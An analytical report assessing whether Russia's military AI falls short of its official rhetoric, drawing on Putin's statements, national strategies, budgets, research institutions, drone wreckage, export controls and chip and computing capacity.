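# Is Russia's military AI far weaker than its rhetoric suggests?

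## What Russia has said about military AI since 2017

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work that used to need a trained person, such as finding a vehicle in drone video, steering a missile in its last seconds or sorting reports for a commander. Russian leaders have talked about it a great deal since 2017, calling AI decisive for national power, writing it into national strategies and telling the arms industry to build it into new weapons. Outside specialists have mostly doubted that Russia's progress matches these statements, a doubt reflected in the title of Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*. The war in Ukraine has made it harder to judge whether they are right, because some Russian drones now fly there with AI on board.

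Part of the disagreement is about what "Russian AI" covers, since a claim can be true of drones and false of everything else. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which need a great deal of computing power to train. Applied AI means a narrow function, such as recognising objects in video, built into a weapon or a piece of software. A military can try to spread AI across the whole force, from air defence to logistics, or it can put a little applied AI on board cheap drones, which is much easier. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Russia as having stayed out of the competition to build frontier models. Russian developers mostly adapt Western and Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

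### The remark of 1 September 2017

The best-known Russian statement on the subject is Vladimir Putin's remark to students about AI on the first day of the 2017 school year, as reported by GantNews: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was speaking at a national "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow, which the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The videos shown that day covered topics such as nuclear icebreakers and a space launch centre.

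The shorter version of Putin's sentence is a headline paraphrase. The state-funded broadcaster RT titled its report *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, and Fortune ran a similar headline on Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, though the article quotes the full sentence. The paraphrase changes the meaning little. Meyer complained of a more serious misreading, in which some "more excitable outlets" had Putin saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world.

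Putin's other remarks around the sentence suggest otherwise. According to the translation in the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly position. He said that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost to the enemy's would have to surrender. The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* pointed out at the time that the famous sentence itself was not specifically about military uses.

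Putin's sentence is about whoever leads in AI and does not claim that Russia does, and his promise to share is conditional. The Kremlin's official English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), cannot be used to check the exact wording because it contains only his opening remarks, which do not include the AI passage. Those remarks are fairly humble for a speech with a reputation as a declaration of AI supremacy. Putin told the children that some countries had technology and administrative tools "much more effective than ours".

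### Strategies, decrees and a commission

Two years later, Decree 490 of 10 October 2019, the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. It also ordered a federal project on AI, yearly progress reports to the president, and funding in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy covers the whole economy and has obvious dual-use applications. In 2022, the defence ministry followed with its own concept for weapons that use AI.

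In November 2023 Putin said the West must not have a monopoly on AI. He had warned in 2017 against anyone holding one. In the 2023 remarks he also complained that some Western search systems and models ignored Russian language and culture, and he promised a much more ambitious strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). Russia updated its strategy in February 2024. CSIS notes that the updated version names the United States and China as the leading powers in AI and acknowledges Russia's limited access to advanced computing and to international scientific cooperation.

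The military instructions grew more specific in 2025. In April Putin chaired the Military-Industrial Commission, which deals with the firms, design bureaus, laboratories and suppliers that develop and produce the country's weapons. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025) records him asking for more "protected domestic software and AI products" in automated battle command systems. He said the first to use AI in the military sphere would have "huge advantages on the battlefield". He also said that the troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year but still did not have enough.

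In June 2025, CSIS reports, Putin ordered that the next State Armament Program, the ten-year plan for re-equipping the armed forces, be built around advanced technology, particularly AI. By December the plan for 2027–2036 was ready for his approval. The Kremlin statement in TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) promises wide use of "innovative technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". Its priorities include strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, electronic warfare and robotic systems, but AI is not listed separately. Because the programme is secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the money goes to AI. Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reported that, around the same time, Putin put AI for defence and national security first on the agenda of a Security Council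 meeting.

Civilian AI policy was also moving closer to the security services. In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which he described as vital to sovereignty (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He also insisted that defence, the security services and public administration use only AI developed in Russia. That demand is hard to reconcile with the practice of building on foreign open-weight models, and it is unclear how much of a "sovereign" model may derive from foreign ones.

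Decree 116 of 26 February 2026 then created a presidential commission on AI. Its remit covers Russian language models, computing infrastructure, electronic components and energy supply. CSIS notes that its members include the defence minister and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, alongside economic officials and companies such as Yandex. A draft AI law that the government released for discussion in March 2026 entirely exempts defence and security uses.

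In September 2026 Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission that work on AI would continue under the armament programmes, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026). He sounded more cautious in October. Telyashev's *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК* (2026) reports that at the Valdai discussion club Putin recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of five American missiles and rightly disbelieved it. Putin said an algorithm would have treated the data as grounds for a retaliatory strike.

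On 26 November, Putin called for mass adoption of AI across Russia and warned of the risks of falling behind at AI Journey, the yearly conference of the state-controlled bank Sber, according to Nefedova's *Нейронные звезды* (2026). The headlines were again a little stronger than the speech. RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) says in its headline that AI may become a more powerful weapon (*оружие*) in human hands. The article quotes him using *орудие*, a tool, which differs by one letter, and he meant a tool for creation as well as for harm.

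Putin made similar remarks on 5 December, when he met young scientists in St Petersburg. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Путин отметил использование ИИ в ВС России в процессах управления войсками* (2026) refers to the use of AI in commanding troops, and the article quotes him describing very active work in troop command and in the search for new means of warfare. He did not name any system that a unit has in service.

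### Three kinds of claim

Some of Russia's statements about military AI are about how much AI matters, some set targets, and some describe weapons that supposedly exist, so they can't all be judged by the same standard.

The 2017 remark and the April 2025 line about "huge advantages" are both claims about AI's importance. Russian weakness in AI cannot refute them, just as a country with no oil can correctly say that oil matters. Russia's effort could still fall short of its rhetoric. If the president calls a technology decisive but budgets, institutions and careers go elsewhere, the state is not acting on its own words. If anything, a poor Russian showing in frontier AI would make the 2017 remark look like an expression of worry.

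Targets are easier to test, though only over time. At AI Journey in December 2024 Putin said that Russia "must become a global leader" in creating and applying AI, in words that the Plekhanov Russian University of Economics quotes on a forum page. The word "must" describes a future that has not arrived. The updated strategy gives numbers for some of that future, and CSIS lists them:

- Universities are to turn out 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022.
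- The yearly market for AI services is to grow from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to 60 billion, or about $760 million.
- Researchers are to publish 450 papers a year at top conferences and another 450 in journals.
- Companies are to raise their yearly spending on AI from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion.
- National computing capacity is to reach one exaflop.

It is too early in 2026 to say that Russia has missed its 2030 targets, but its pace towards them can be judged. The graduate target, for example, requires growth of roughly 23 per cent a year from 2022. Russia could also reach its target of a $760 million AI services market and still be far from being Putin's "global leader", because that market would be small for a country that aims to lead the world.

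Claims about existing weapons can be proved false. Russian state media came close to making such claims in 2017, when they described cruise missiles in development that would analyse radar signals and decide their own height, speed and direction. Manufacturers go further. In 2021 the head of the drone maker Kronshtadt said that its large Orion drone was acquiring autonomous features in phases, and the company showed an automated operator workstation at the Dubai Airshow. CSIS reads that system as decision support for a human crew and treats the firm as a cautionary case. Nobody can check a claim like Kronshtadt's, though, without knowing what "autonomous" is supposed to mean.

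### One drone flight, three degrees of autonomy

A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. A crew might launch one towards a road some kilometres away, where an army truck stands at the edge of a wood, with a farmer's tractor a little further on.

Under operator control, the pilot watches video from the drone's camera over a radio link and steers until impact. The link is the weak point because electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links, satellite navigation and radar, can cut it at any moment. If the video cuts out 300 metres from a target truck, the drone will probably miss.

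Terminal guidance automates only the end of the flight. The pilot still finds and chooses the target, for example a truck rather than a tractor, and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone, so jamming that starts at 300 metres now comes too late.

With autonomous target selection, the crew loads a search area and the kinds of object to look for before launch, but no one marks or approves the specific target. The drone flies out, perhaps without a radio link, and its software compares camera images with patterns it has learned. When the software classifies an object as a military truck, the drone dives at it, and no one is in a position to stop the strike if the object is actually a tractor.

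The hardware may look much alike in all three cases, and a small computer built from dual-use components (civilian parts that also work in weapons) may be enough to run the software. This is one reason descriptions easily mislead readers. A manufacturer can truthfully say that a drone with terminal guidance "uses AI to hit its target", and a reader may well think the drone chooses its own targets. A drone can also navigate without satellites and still leave the choice of target to a person. Official language is not always clearer. The 2012 American directive quoted by The War Zone calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying how much judgment is appropriate on any of these flights.

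A weapon that supposedly exists is "weaker than the rhetoric" if someone has claimed it performs a particular function and it does not do so in the field, does so only without jamming, or exists in such small numbers that it hardly matters. A drone that reliably follows a marked truck would count as weaker if its maker had advertised autonomous target selection, however many trucks it destroyed. Conversely, a cheap drone that no official ever boasted about may do more than the famous programmes, but that would be evidence about drones, with little bearing on Russian command systems or frontier models.

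## What specialists found in Russian documents, budgets and institutions

Outsiders can't inspect Russian weapons programmes, so much of what they know comes from written sources. Samuel Bendett and Katarzyna Zysk have studied those on military AI extensively. Bendett is an adviser at CNA, a research organisation near Washington, and a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Zysk is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in Oslo. Both expect Russian military AI to fall short of official claims, but warn against dismissing it.

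### What they read

Bendett's 2024 CNAS paper, *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West*, relies mainly on official statements, Russian-language media, and articles by serving and retired officers, military scientists and academics. These sources are good evidence of what the Russian military wants but much weaker evidence of what works, because an officer who writes about "intellectualised" warfare may be describing a tested system or only a hope.

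Zysk uses similar material, along with defence ministry web pages. For information on funding, she also uses Russian news agencies and the business and technology press. Some of this material can become public late. The defence ministry's 2022 concept for AI weapons appeared to be secret when she was writing in early 2023, and according to CNAS it became public at the United Nations that March.

The two specialists' work is connected. Zysk repeatedly cites *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a CNA survey of civilian and military work. Bendett is also an associate of CSIS. Agreement among these researchers should therefore count for somewhat less than agreement among researchers with no ties to each other.

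### Why they expect a gap

The invasion of Ukraine exposed a large gap between what Russia had said about its armed forces and what they could do. Bendett thinks the same is probably true of Russia's military AI, but he infers this from the wider gap, not from a test of any AI system. In 2024 he found it difficult even to estimate whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and he called his assessments preliminary.

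He places Russia behind the United States and China in AI for the near to medium term, but he still expects Russian AI to cause real trouble for the West. He expects this partly because the state keeps committing money, universities and industry to AI, and partly because a government that believes it is falling behind may accept more risk in how it uses the technology. If he is right about that, Russia's use of AI could become more dangerous even as its AI capabilities become weaker.

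Zysk focuses on how Russia tries to innovate. The state pays for most AI development and largely decides what to develop. She grants that backing from Putin and the high command can get a conservative military to adopt new technology. But officials are more likely to fund projects for political reasons than on merit, and companies with guaranteed funding have little reason to compete or take risks. Corruption, red tape and weak intellectual property rights make these problems worse. Russia has also tried to copy the American practice of drawing on civilian research, but Zysk sees no evidence that its leaders considered how differently that practice might work under their own political and legal system.

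Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, similarly considers Russia's whole military research base too centralised for genuine innovation, and thinks the country can only hope to be "good enough" against its rivals. That is a damning verdict on its prospects in frontier AI, but less so for applied AI on a cheap drone, which may only need to be good enough.

Some of the apparent gap comes from vocabulary. Russian writers distinguish *avtomatizatsiya*, which covers remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from *intellektualizatsiya*, which means adding machine learning and related techniques. Russia has decades of experience with automation. Zysk mentions the Soviet P-700 Granit anti-ship missile, whose on-board computer is supposed to have run AI algorithms. Machine learning is newer and less advanced in Russia, so a list of "AI weapons" that mixes the two makes the country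 look further ahead than it is.

Zysk lists many programmes, from fighter aircraft with target recognition to a command system that proposes courses of action to generals. The military reportedly first tried out the command system in a 2019 exercise. Many of the listed programmes are "reportedly" in use or still in development. Zysk describes the Uran-9, a tracked combat robot, only as a machine that the army planned to take into "experimental military service".

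She concludes that deployment is limited and that Russian military AI is at an early stage of maturity. She expects Russia to keep adding AI to older weapons gradually, and thinks it unlikely to become a global leader under present conditions. But she argues that some of Russia's problems push it towards AI. An army that has lost many people and much equipment has good reason to look for software that makes up for the losses.

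Almost any outcome would fit the conclusion that Russia's military AI is "weak, but not to be dismissed." The research institutions, budgets and records of individual firms make it more specific.

### Era, the Advanced Research Foundation and Rostec

Russia created the Advanced Research Foundation in 2012 to develop risky, potentially disruptive technology with civilian and military uses. It is the nearest Russian counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Zysk says its main programmes include the Marker ground robot, an unmanned tank called Udar, an autonomous deep-sea vehicle and work on superconductors. She does not report that any of them has entered regular service.

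The foundation's budget was small and repeatedly fell short of plans. It was 3.8 billion roubles in 2013, about €90 million, and 3.3 billion in 2014. The government had planned 4.5 billion a year for 2015 and 2016 but cut the budget by a tenth instead. Despite a later promise to hold funding steady, it fell from 3.8 billion to 3.4 billion. DARPA received about €3.57 billion in 2022, roughly forty times the foundation's 2013 budget. Russian engineers cost less than American ones, but the difference is far smaller than that.

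Era, the defence ministry's "technopolis" at Anapa on the Black Sea, opened in 2018. The ministry wanted to turn ideas into working weapons faster by putting military scientists, universities and arms manufacturers in one place. Era gained an AI laboratory in September 2019. It also has a workshop for prototypes and small production runs, with 3D printers for metal, plastic and ceramics. Much of its staff was to come from "scientific companies", units of conscripts who do research as their military service. The ministry planned to move 20 of these units to Era by 2020 but had moved eight by 2022. It promised housing to Era's officers and civilian employees, partly to encourage conscripts to stay on after their service.

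Rostec is a state corporation that owns many of the companies that build weapons and equipment, including Kalashnikov, the truck maker Kamaz and the electronics group Ruselectronics. Zysk counts it among the most prominent industrial players in military AI, with laboratories across the industry working on smart munitions, counter-drone systems and face recognition. Rostec has also tested AI in its factories, on a platform that tracks engine manufacturing and simulates engine trials.

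Rostec also has the clearest connection to the front. The Russian army widely uses loitering munitions made by ZALA Aero, a drone maker that CSIS describes as structurally linked to Kalashnikov. ZALA also sells to civilian customers. CSIS found that AI has worked best in Russian companies with both military and civilian customers, because they collect more varied data and can keep retraining their software. This fits Zysk's complaint about firms that depend on the state, but it also means her criticism applies less to some of the companies that matter most in the war.

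The defence ministry's innovation directorate oversees this network, which by official count includes more than 1,200 organisations in 25 regions. In September 2022, official sources said the directorate had over 500 projects, with 222 due for completion that year. These figures indicate a lot of activity, but not how many of the projects involved AI or produced something a soldier could use.

The ministry also set up a department for AI in 2021, after it had done too little to put AI to practical use, and planned to use Era to test the projects the department chose. In 2022 it announced a Military AI Center to collect data and coordinate projects. Jacobsen's *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War* quotes Bendett telling an interviewer in late 2025 that "we've heard nothing more about it" since. The centre may have failed, or it may be working in secret. The current output of Era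 and the foundation is also hard to establish, because the ministry now publishes so little.

### The civilian AI budgets

The best-documented cuts are in two civilian plans: the federal AI project, which funds the national AI strategy, and the AI roadmap, a development plan first drafted under Sber. Zysk gives the totals, but the roadmap's two versions cover periods of different length, so yearly sums are a fairer comparison.

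| Plan | Before | After | Yearly average | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI project, state money | 124.8 billion roubles over four years | 27.7 billion over the same period | 31.2 billion → 6.9 billion | 78% |
| AI roadmap, state money | 56.8 billion over four years | 24.6 billion over seven years | 14.2 billion → 3.5 billion | 75% |
| AI roadmap, money from outside the budget | 334 billion to 2024 | 111 billion to 2030 | about 84 billion → 16 billion | 81% |

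The yearly averages are based on the assumptions that the cut to the federal project left its four-year span unchanged and that the outside money was spread over the same years as the state money. The roadmap's total state funding fell by 57 per cent, and the smaller sum has to cover more years, so the yearly cut is much deeper. Inflation made the real fall larger still.

Funding for the two plans fell at different times. Russian media reported the cut to the federal project in August 2020, when the finance ministry was looking for money because of the pandemic. The ministry had already asked to block the budget of the wider digital programme and move the money into a reserve fund. The new roadmap came in December 2022, after the invasion, and Zysk attributes its lower figures partly to an attempt to adapt to sanctions.

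The roadmap's forecast for the domestic AI technology market also shrank, from 160 billion roubles by 2024 in the 2019 version to 14 billion in the 2022 version. The lower figure looks realistic beside CSIS's figure of 12 billion roubles for the AI services market in 2022, though the two may define the market differently.

This is strong evidence that the state did not treat civilian AI as decisive when money was tight, but it reveals little about military AI. Russia keeps its spending on military AI secret, and because AI is one ingredient in many weapons programmes, a single figure would be hard to calculate even with access to the accounts. Meanwhile, the 2023 budget raised the share for the armed forces and security services from 24 per cent to about 33 per cent, or 9.5 trillion roubles. The reduced federal AI project, at 6.9 billion roubles a year, is less than a thousandth of that.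 The defence ministry could have replaced all the money the civilian project lost without visibly changing its own total.

The figures also predate the targets in the 2024 strategy, so they are a poor guide to what Russia spends now.

### Kronshtadt's swarms

Advertised weapons are easier to check than budgets, at least when the manufacturer describes them in detail. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion, has promoted swarms since 2021. A human operator would plan the mission and designate targets, and software would fly the aircraft and divide the work among them. An unmanned combat aircraft called Grom would command up to ten small drones, some to scout and return, others to strike. The drones would share data continuously, and if the group lost its leader, another drone would take over.

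In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another drone maker to write swarm-control software. CSIS takes this as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempt had failed, although companies also bring in partners for other reasons. At the Army-2024 arms show Kronshtadt displayed an updated Grom airframe but nothing to suggest that the aircraft was ready for service. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian military personnel it spoke to could not confirm any use either. Because Russia has been willing to try unfinished weapons in Ukraine, this lack of evidence is more significant than it would be in peacetime.

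Russia used the Orion in combat, and Ukrainian forces shot it down repeatedly. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found many commercial American parts but none of the advanced computing hardware that on-board AI usually needs. CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance. However, Kronshtadt said in 2021 that operational Orions already had an AI-assisted display for the crew. The wreckage can't confirm or refute this, because that software would run at the operator's workstation on the ground.

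Some of Kronshtadt's work had substance. With a state aviation institute, it developed Mushtra-E, a system for retraining a drone's image-recognition software on the user's own footage. This addresses a real problem, because targets and camouflage keep changing on the battlefield. But by August 2025 industry observers increasingly described the company as heading for bankruptcy. It had lost a strategic investor, its debts were growing and subcontractors were suing it.

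In 2021, Kronshtadt's announcements were a very poor guide to Russian capabilities. It is less clear how far the case generalises, because CSIS chose it as a warning and discussed it alongside companies such as ZALA that did better.

### From alarm to doubt, with a detour

Western opinion of Russian military AI has fluctuated. Putin's remark in 2017 produced alarmed headlines. In a 2019 journal article cited by Zysk, *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, the British analyst Keith Dear compared Putin's rhetoric with evidence such as university rankings.

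Despite the earlier doubts, a June 2021 trade-press article featuring Edmonds and Bendett (2021) described Russia as advancing faster than expected. CNA summarised its own research more cautiously, concluding that Russia might not be a main source of AI innovation but made it a priority to invest in AI and exploit it. That summer, AI was a prominent theme at the Russian military's annual Army conference. By April 2022, two months into the full-scale invasion, Bendett doubted that Russia's AI boom would survive the war, in an article republished by CNAS (2022). The longer sceptical studies by Zysk and Bendett followed in 2023 and 2024.

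Part of this movement may reflect how much Russia was publishing at the time. Specialists who work from announcements tend to see more progress in years with many announcements, such as 2021.

Bendett's view has shifted a little. In the late 2025 interview with Jacobsen, he mentioned reports that both sides were using AI-enabled drones on a small scale, though he said people still controlled most drones. A year and a half earlier, he had found it hard to say whether Russia was using any AI-enabled drones. In 2026 he told World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* that Russia had strong mathematicians and software developers but had always been weak in hardware. He also blamed the government's internet restrictions for delaying projects by cutting developers off from foreign software and databases. He still describes a capable country held back partly by its own state.

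### Secret programmes and improvised work

The written record has become thinner since 2022. Bendett says that Russian military articles on AI are now mostly superficial, and that three-quarters of an article might summarise Western sources about Western programmes. He has to extrapolate the rest, and assumes that if Ukraine is training AI on battlefield video, Russia must be too. That guess is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from Ukraine. The ministry's 2014 programme for military robots, which CNAS expects to cover autonomy and AI, is secret, as is the armament programme.

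Documents can also omit things that nobody is hiding. Bendett points out that before 2022, military planners barely discussed the small first-person-view drones, flown through a live camera feed, that are now common over the front. Someone who read every Russian military journal in 2021 would still have missed one of the most important weapons of the war.

Much of the wartime work goes on outside the institutions that Zysk and Bendett studied. *Beyond Lessons Learned*, from the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, describes volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers working alongside the ministry's formal research establishment and shortening the time it takes to fix problems at the front. To follow such people, CSIS monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed, and interviewed Ukrainian military personnel. A volunteer workshop that fits a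 small computer and a camera to a drone may never appear in a federal budget or a military journal, and outsiders may first learn of its work when a Ukrainian soldier recovers the wreckage.

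## What chip, computing and workforce records show

A small workshop can put AI on a drone because most of the computing happens beforehand, on the ground. Engineers first train a recognition model by showing it thousands of labelled pictures of trucks and adjusting its parameters until it makes few mistakes. The drone then only has to run the model on each video frame. A compact model might need 10 billion arithmetic operations per frame, or about 300 billion a second at 30 frames a second, and a computer smaller than a bank card can do that.

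Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than the drone has. A large recent model could plausibly require 100 trillion trillion operations (10²⁶) to train, which would take a computer running at the drone's 300 billion operations a second about ten million years. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and run them together for weeks or months.

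Sanctions therefore hinder data centres more than drone makers. A drone maker can use boards that shops sell to robotics students, and a smuggler can carry a useful number in a suitcase. CSIS notes that limits on size, weight and power keep the most advanced chips off drones anyway. A data centre needs thousands of the most tightly controlled chips, plus networking equipment, spares and a lot of electricity. But a loitering munition destroys its computer when it strikes, so drone makers have to keep buying boards, while a data centre's chips work for years.

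### Export controls and Russia's own chip plants

Western governments began restricting dual-use exports to Russia in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea (Re: Russia, 2023). Those controls mainly targeted long-term oil and gas development, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the KSE Institute in Kyiv. The 2022 controls focused on the war. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and their partners restricted 50 categories of "common high priority" goods. Integrated circuits are in the top tier because guided weapons need them and Russia makes too few. American rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology.

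The new controls soon affected processors that Russia could design but not make. The Russian company MCST designs Elbrus processors, which are used in air defence computers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly ended its agreement with MCST after the invasion, according to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study from a London defence institute. MCST announced that it would move production to Mikron, a plant in Zelenograd near Moscow, and in autumn 2024 the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that Mikron had begun production. But RUSI found no business relationship between the two companies in their financial records for 2024 and 2025. Small-scale production may continue, at Mikron or through foreign intermediaries.

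Russia can currently make chips only at the 90-nanometre level, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (2026). American plants work at 4 nanometres and Chinese ones at about 7. The numbers refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller ones generally allow more computing for the same power. Mikron agreed in 2011 to make 65-nanometre chips with STMicroelectronics, but they suspended the work after the 2014 sanctions. The government's new deadline for mass production is 2028, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024). The chip designer Baikal Electronics abandoned a 65-nanometre trial in November 2025 because it could not get enough bare chips to assemble.

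Russia's official chipmaking timetable keeps slipping. Shilov's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* gives the government's targets as 90 nanometres by the end of 2025, 28 by 2027 and 14 by 2030. But a strategy document that CNews obtained for *В России построят три новых микроэлектронных фабрики* (2026) schedules preparations for a 14-nanometre plant to start in 2027 and construction to end by 2036. CNews reported in September 2026 that a deputy industry minister also gave 2036 as the date for making military chips entirely in Russia.

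Russia also lacks the machines that print circuits onto silicon. *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that the first Russian-made one, which works at 350 nanometres, went on sale in 2026, and that its maker plans to start producing a 130-nanometre version in 2027. CNews reported that a chip plant being prepared at Alabuga, where Russia also builds attack drones, was advertising in August for people who could get foreign equipment working, including machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

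The chip industry is short of money too. Profit from sales at Angstrem, a major supplier to the defence ministry, fell from 846 million roubles to 16.5 million in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). The company still has 236 billion roubles of liabilities, mostly from a failed project to build a plant for 110–130-nanometre chips. The government plans to spend 250 billion roubles, about $3.3 billion, on the whole microelectronics industry between 2026 and 2028.

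Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that Russian plants can make microcontrollers and specialised processors for the military and industry. Many military functions do not need the newest chips. But a 90-nanometre processor would struggle to recognise objects in live video on the power a small drone can supply, and it is useless for a modern AI data centre, so Russia has to import chips for both.

### What Ukraine found in the wreckage

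Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. By January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 electronic components. From those found in drones, CSIS selected the processors, memory and sensors, the three kinds of hardware that on-board AI needs. It sorted the resulting 705 components by the country where each maker is headquartered.

| Kind of part | Components | US-headquartered share | Approximate US number |
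|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | 265 |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | 84 |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | 45 |
| Total | 705 | 56% | 394 |

Because two-thirds of the components are processors, the total comes out close to the processor share.

The 56 per cent is a share of database entries, not of all the parts Russia uses. A chip used in ten thousand drones may appear only once, the same as a chip from a single prototype. Ukraine can also list only the parts it recovers. CSIS included every processor that could theoretically support AI, so some of the 465 may have done other jobs, such as keeping the aircraft level. The clearest AI hardware in the set is a handful of Jetson modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and other devices.

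The location of a company's headquarters also doesn't show how its parts reach Russia. An American company may design a chip, a factory in Taiwan may make it, and a distributor in China may sell it to a trader who ships it to Moscow. The CSIS analysis counts that chip as American, while trade statistics record the last leg of its journey as a Chinese export. So Chinese companies can account for under 9 per cent of the 705 components while China remains the main supply route.

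China's share of Russia's imports of high-priority goods rose from 54.3 per cent in 2022 to 84.6 per cent in 2025 ($4.21 billion of $4.98 billion), according to CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid*. These totals include machine tools and bearings as well as chips. In a later edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Hong Kong took over from Western suppliers for processors and several other integrated circuits. They suspect that many of those chips are still Western products arriving by a longer route.

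Trade through other routes can rise and fall quickly. Russia's monthly imports of one tier of electronics from India rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they risked sanctions for financing such trade. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to that threat, though Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade.

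### Whether the controls failed

Western chips keep turning up in the wreckage of Russian weapons, so export controls have not cut Russia off. But Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value and stayed low for an extended period, even as its weapons factories expanded. Before the war, the Netherlands was the main supplier of top-tier goods. Its shipments averaged about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong's later shipments barely made up for the loss of the Dutch ones alone. The real fall in imports is probably smaller than the data show, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures and its partners have good reason to hide sales.

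The best contrary evidence is in *Working Around Sanctions*, where Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully made up for the lost supply of two-thirds of strategic products. That figure counts products rather than their value, so Russia could replace most of them and still be short of the expensive ones.

The evidence that Russia pays more is stronger. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that sanctioned goods became more expensive even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other customers, according to a Bank of Finland study reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). For example, the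 value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so each bearing cost about twice as much (Fortune, 2025, citing the bank's research).

Risinger and Hilgenstock put the Chinese premium in 2025 higher still, at about 300 per cent, so Russia paid four times what China's other customers did. But this average covers all high-priority goods, and the premiums were smallest in the two tiers that include chips and communications equipment. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above world prices for most of the war. The result also depends heavily on how researchers treat outliers and combine goods that sellers count in different units.

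Dependence on one supplier is expensive even where Western controls are not the cause. After Ukrainian strikes in April 2025 shut Russia's only fibre-optic cable plant, China supplied the cable instead and raised the price by 150 per cent, CSIS reports. The evidence that dependence also causes delays is weaker. Importers and logistics firms said up to a tenth of Russia's imports were stuck at the Kazakh border by November 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2026), but Russia's own customs checks caused the hold-up, which affected all kinds of goods.

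Sanctions have therefore had some effect on the overall trade, but they have largely failed for drone computers. Even at double the price, a small board costs little compared with the truck it helps to destroy. Higher prices matter more if Russia wants to put a board in every cheap drone instead of only some.

### Computing power and borrowed models

Russia's national AI strategy sets a target of expanding the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second, by 2030. With no interruptions or other users, the 10²⁶-operation training run would take 43 years at 0.073 exaflop and about three years at one exaflop.

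But the official figure may miss a lot of hardware or count it differently. CSIS cites reporting from 2024 that Indian companies had sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them through drug makers. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 10,000 chips. AI training mostly uses low-precision operations, and a recent Nvidia data-centre chip can do about a thousand trillion of these a second, so 10,000 of them would reach ten exaflops, ten times the 2030 target. Supercomputer operators usually count slower, high-precision operations, which may explain much of the mismatch. CSIS does not specify which kind the strategy means, or the year of the 0.073 baseline.

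Ten thousand chips would be plenty for retraining drone software or running a language model for military staffs, but far too few to compete with the leading American laboratories, which have many times more. Russia would also struggle to keep adding more. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Sokolov describes a server that the Russian firm Delta Computers introduced in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. It has room for 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which Western rules forbid exporting to Russia. The firm's founder had admitted earlier that year that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips".

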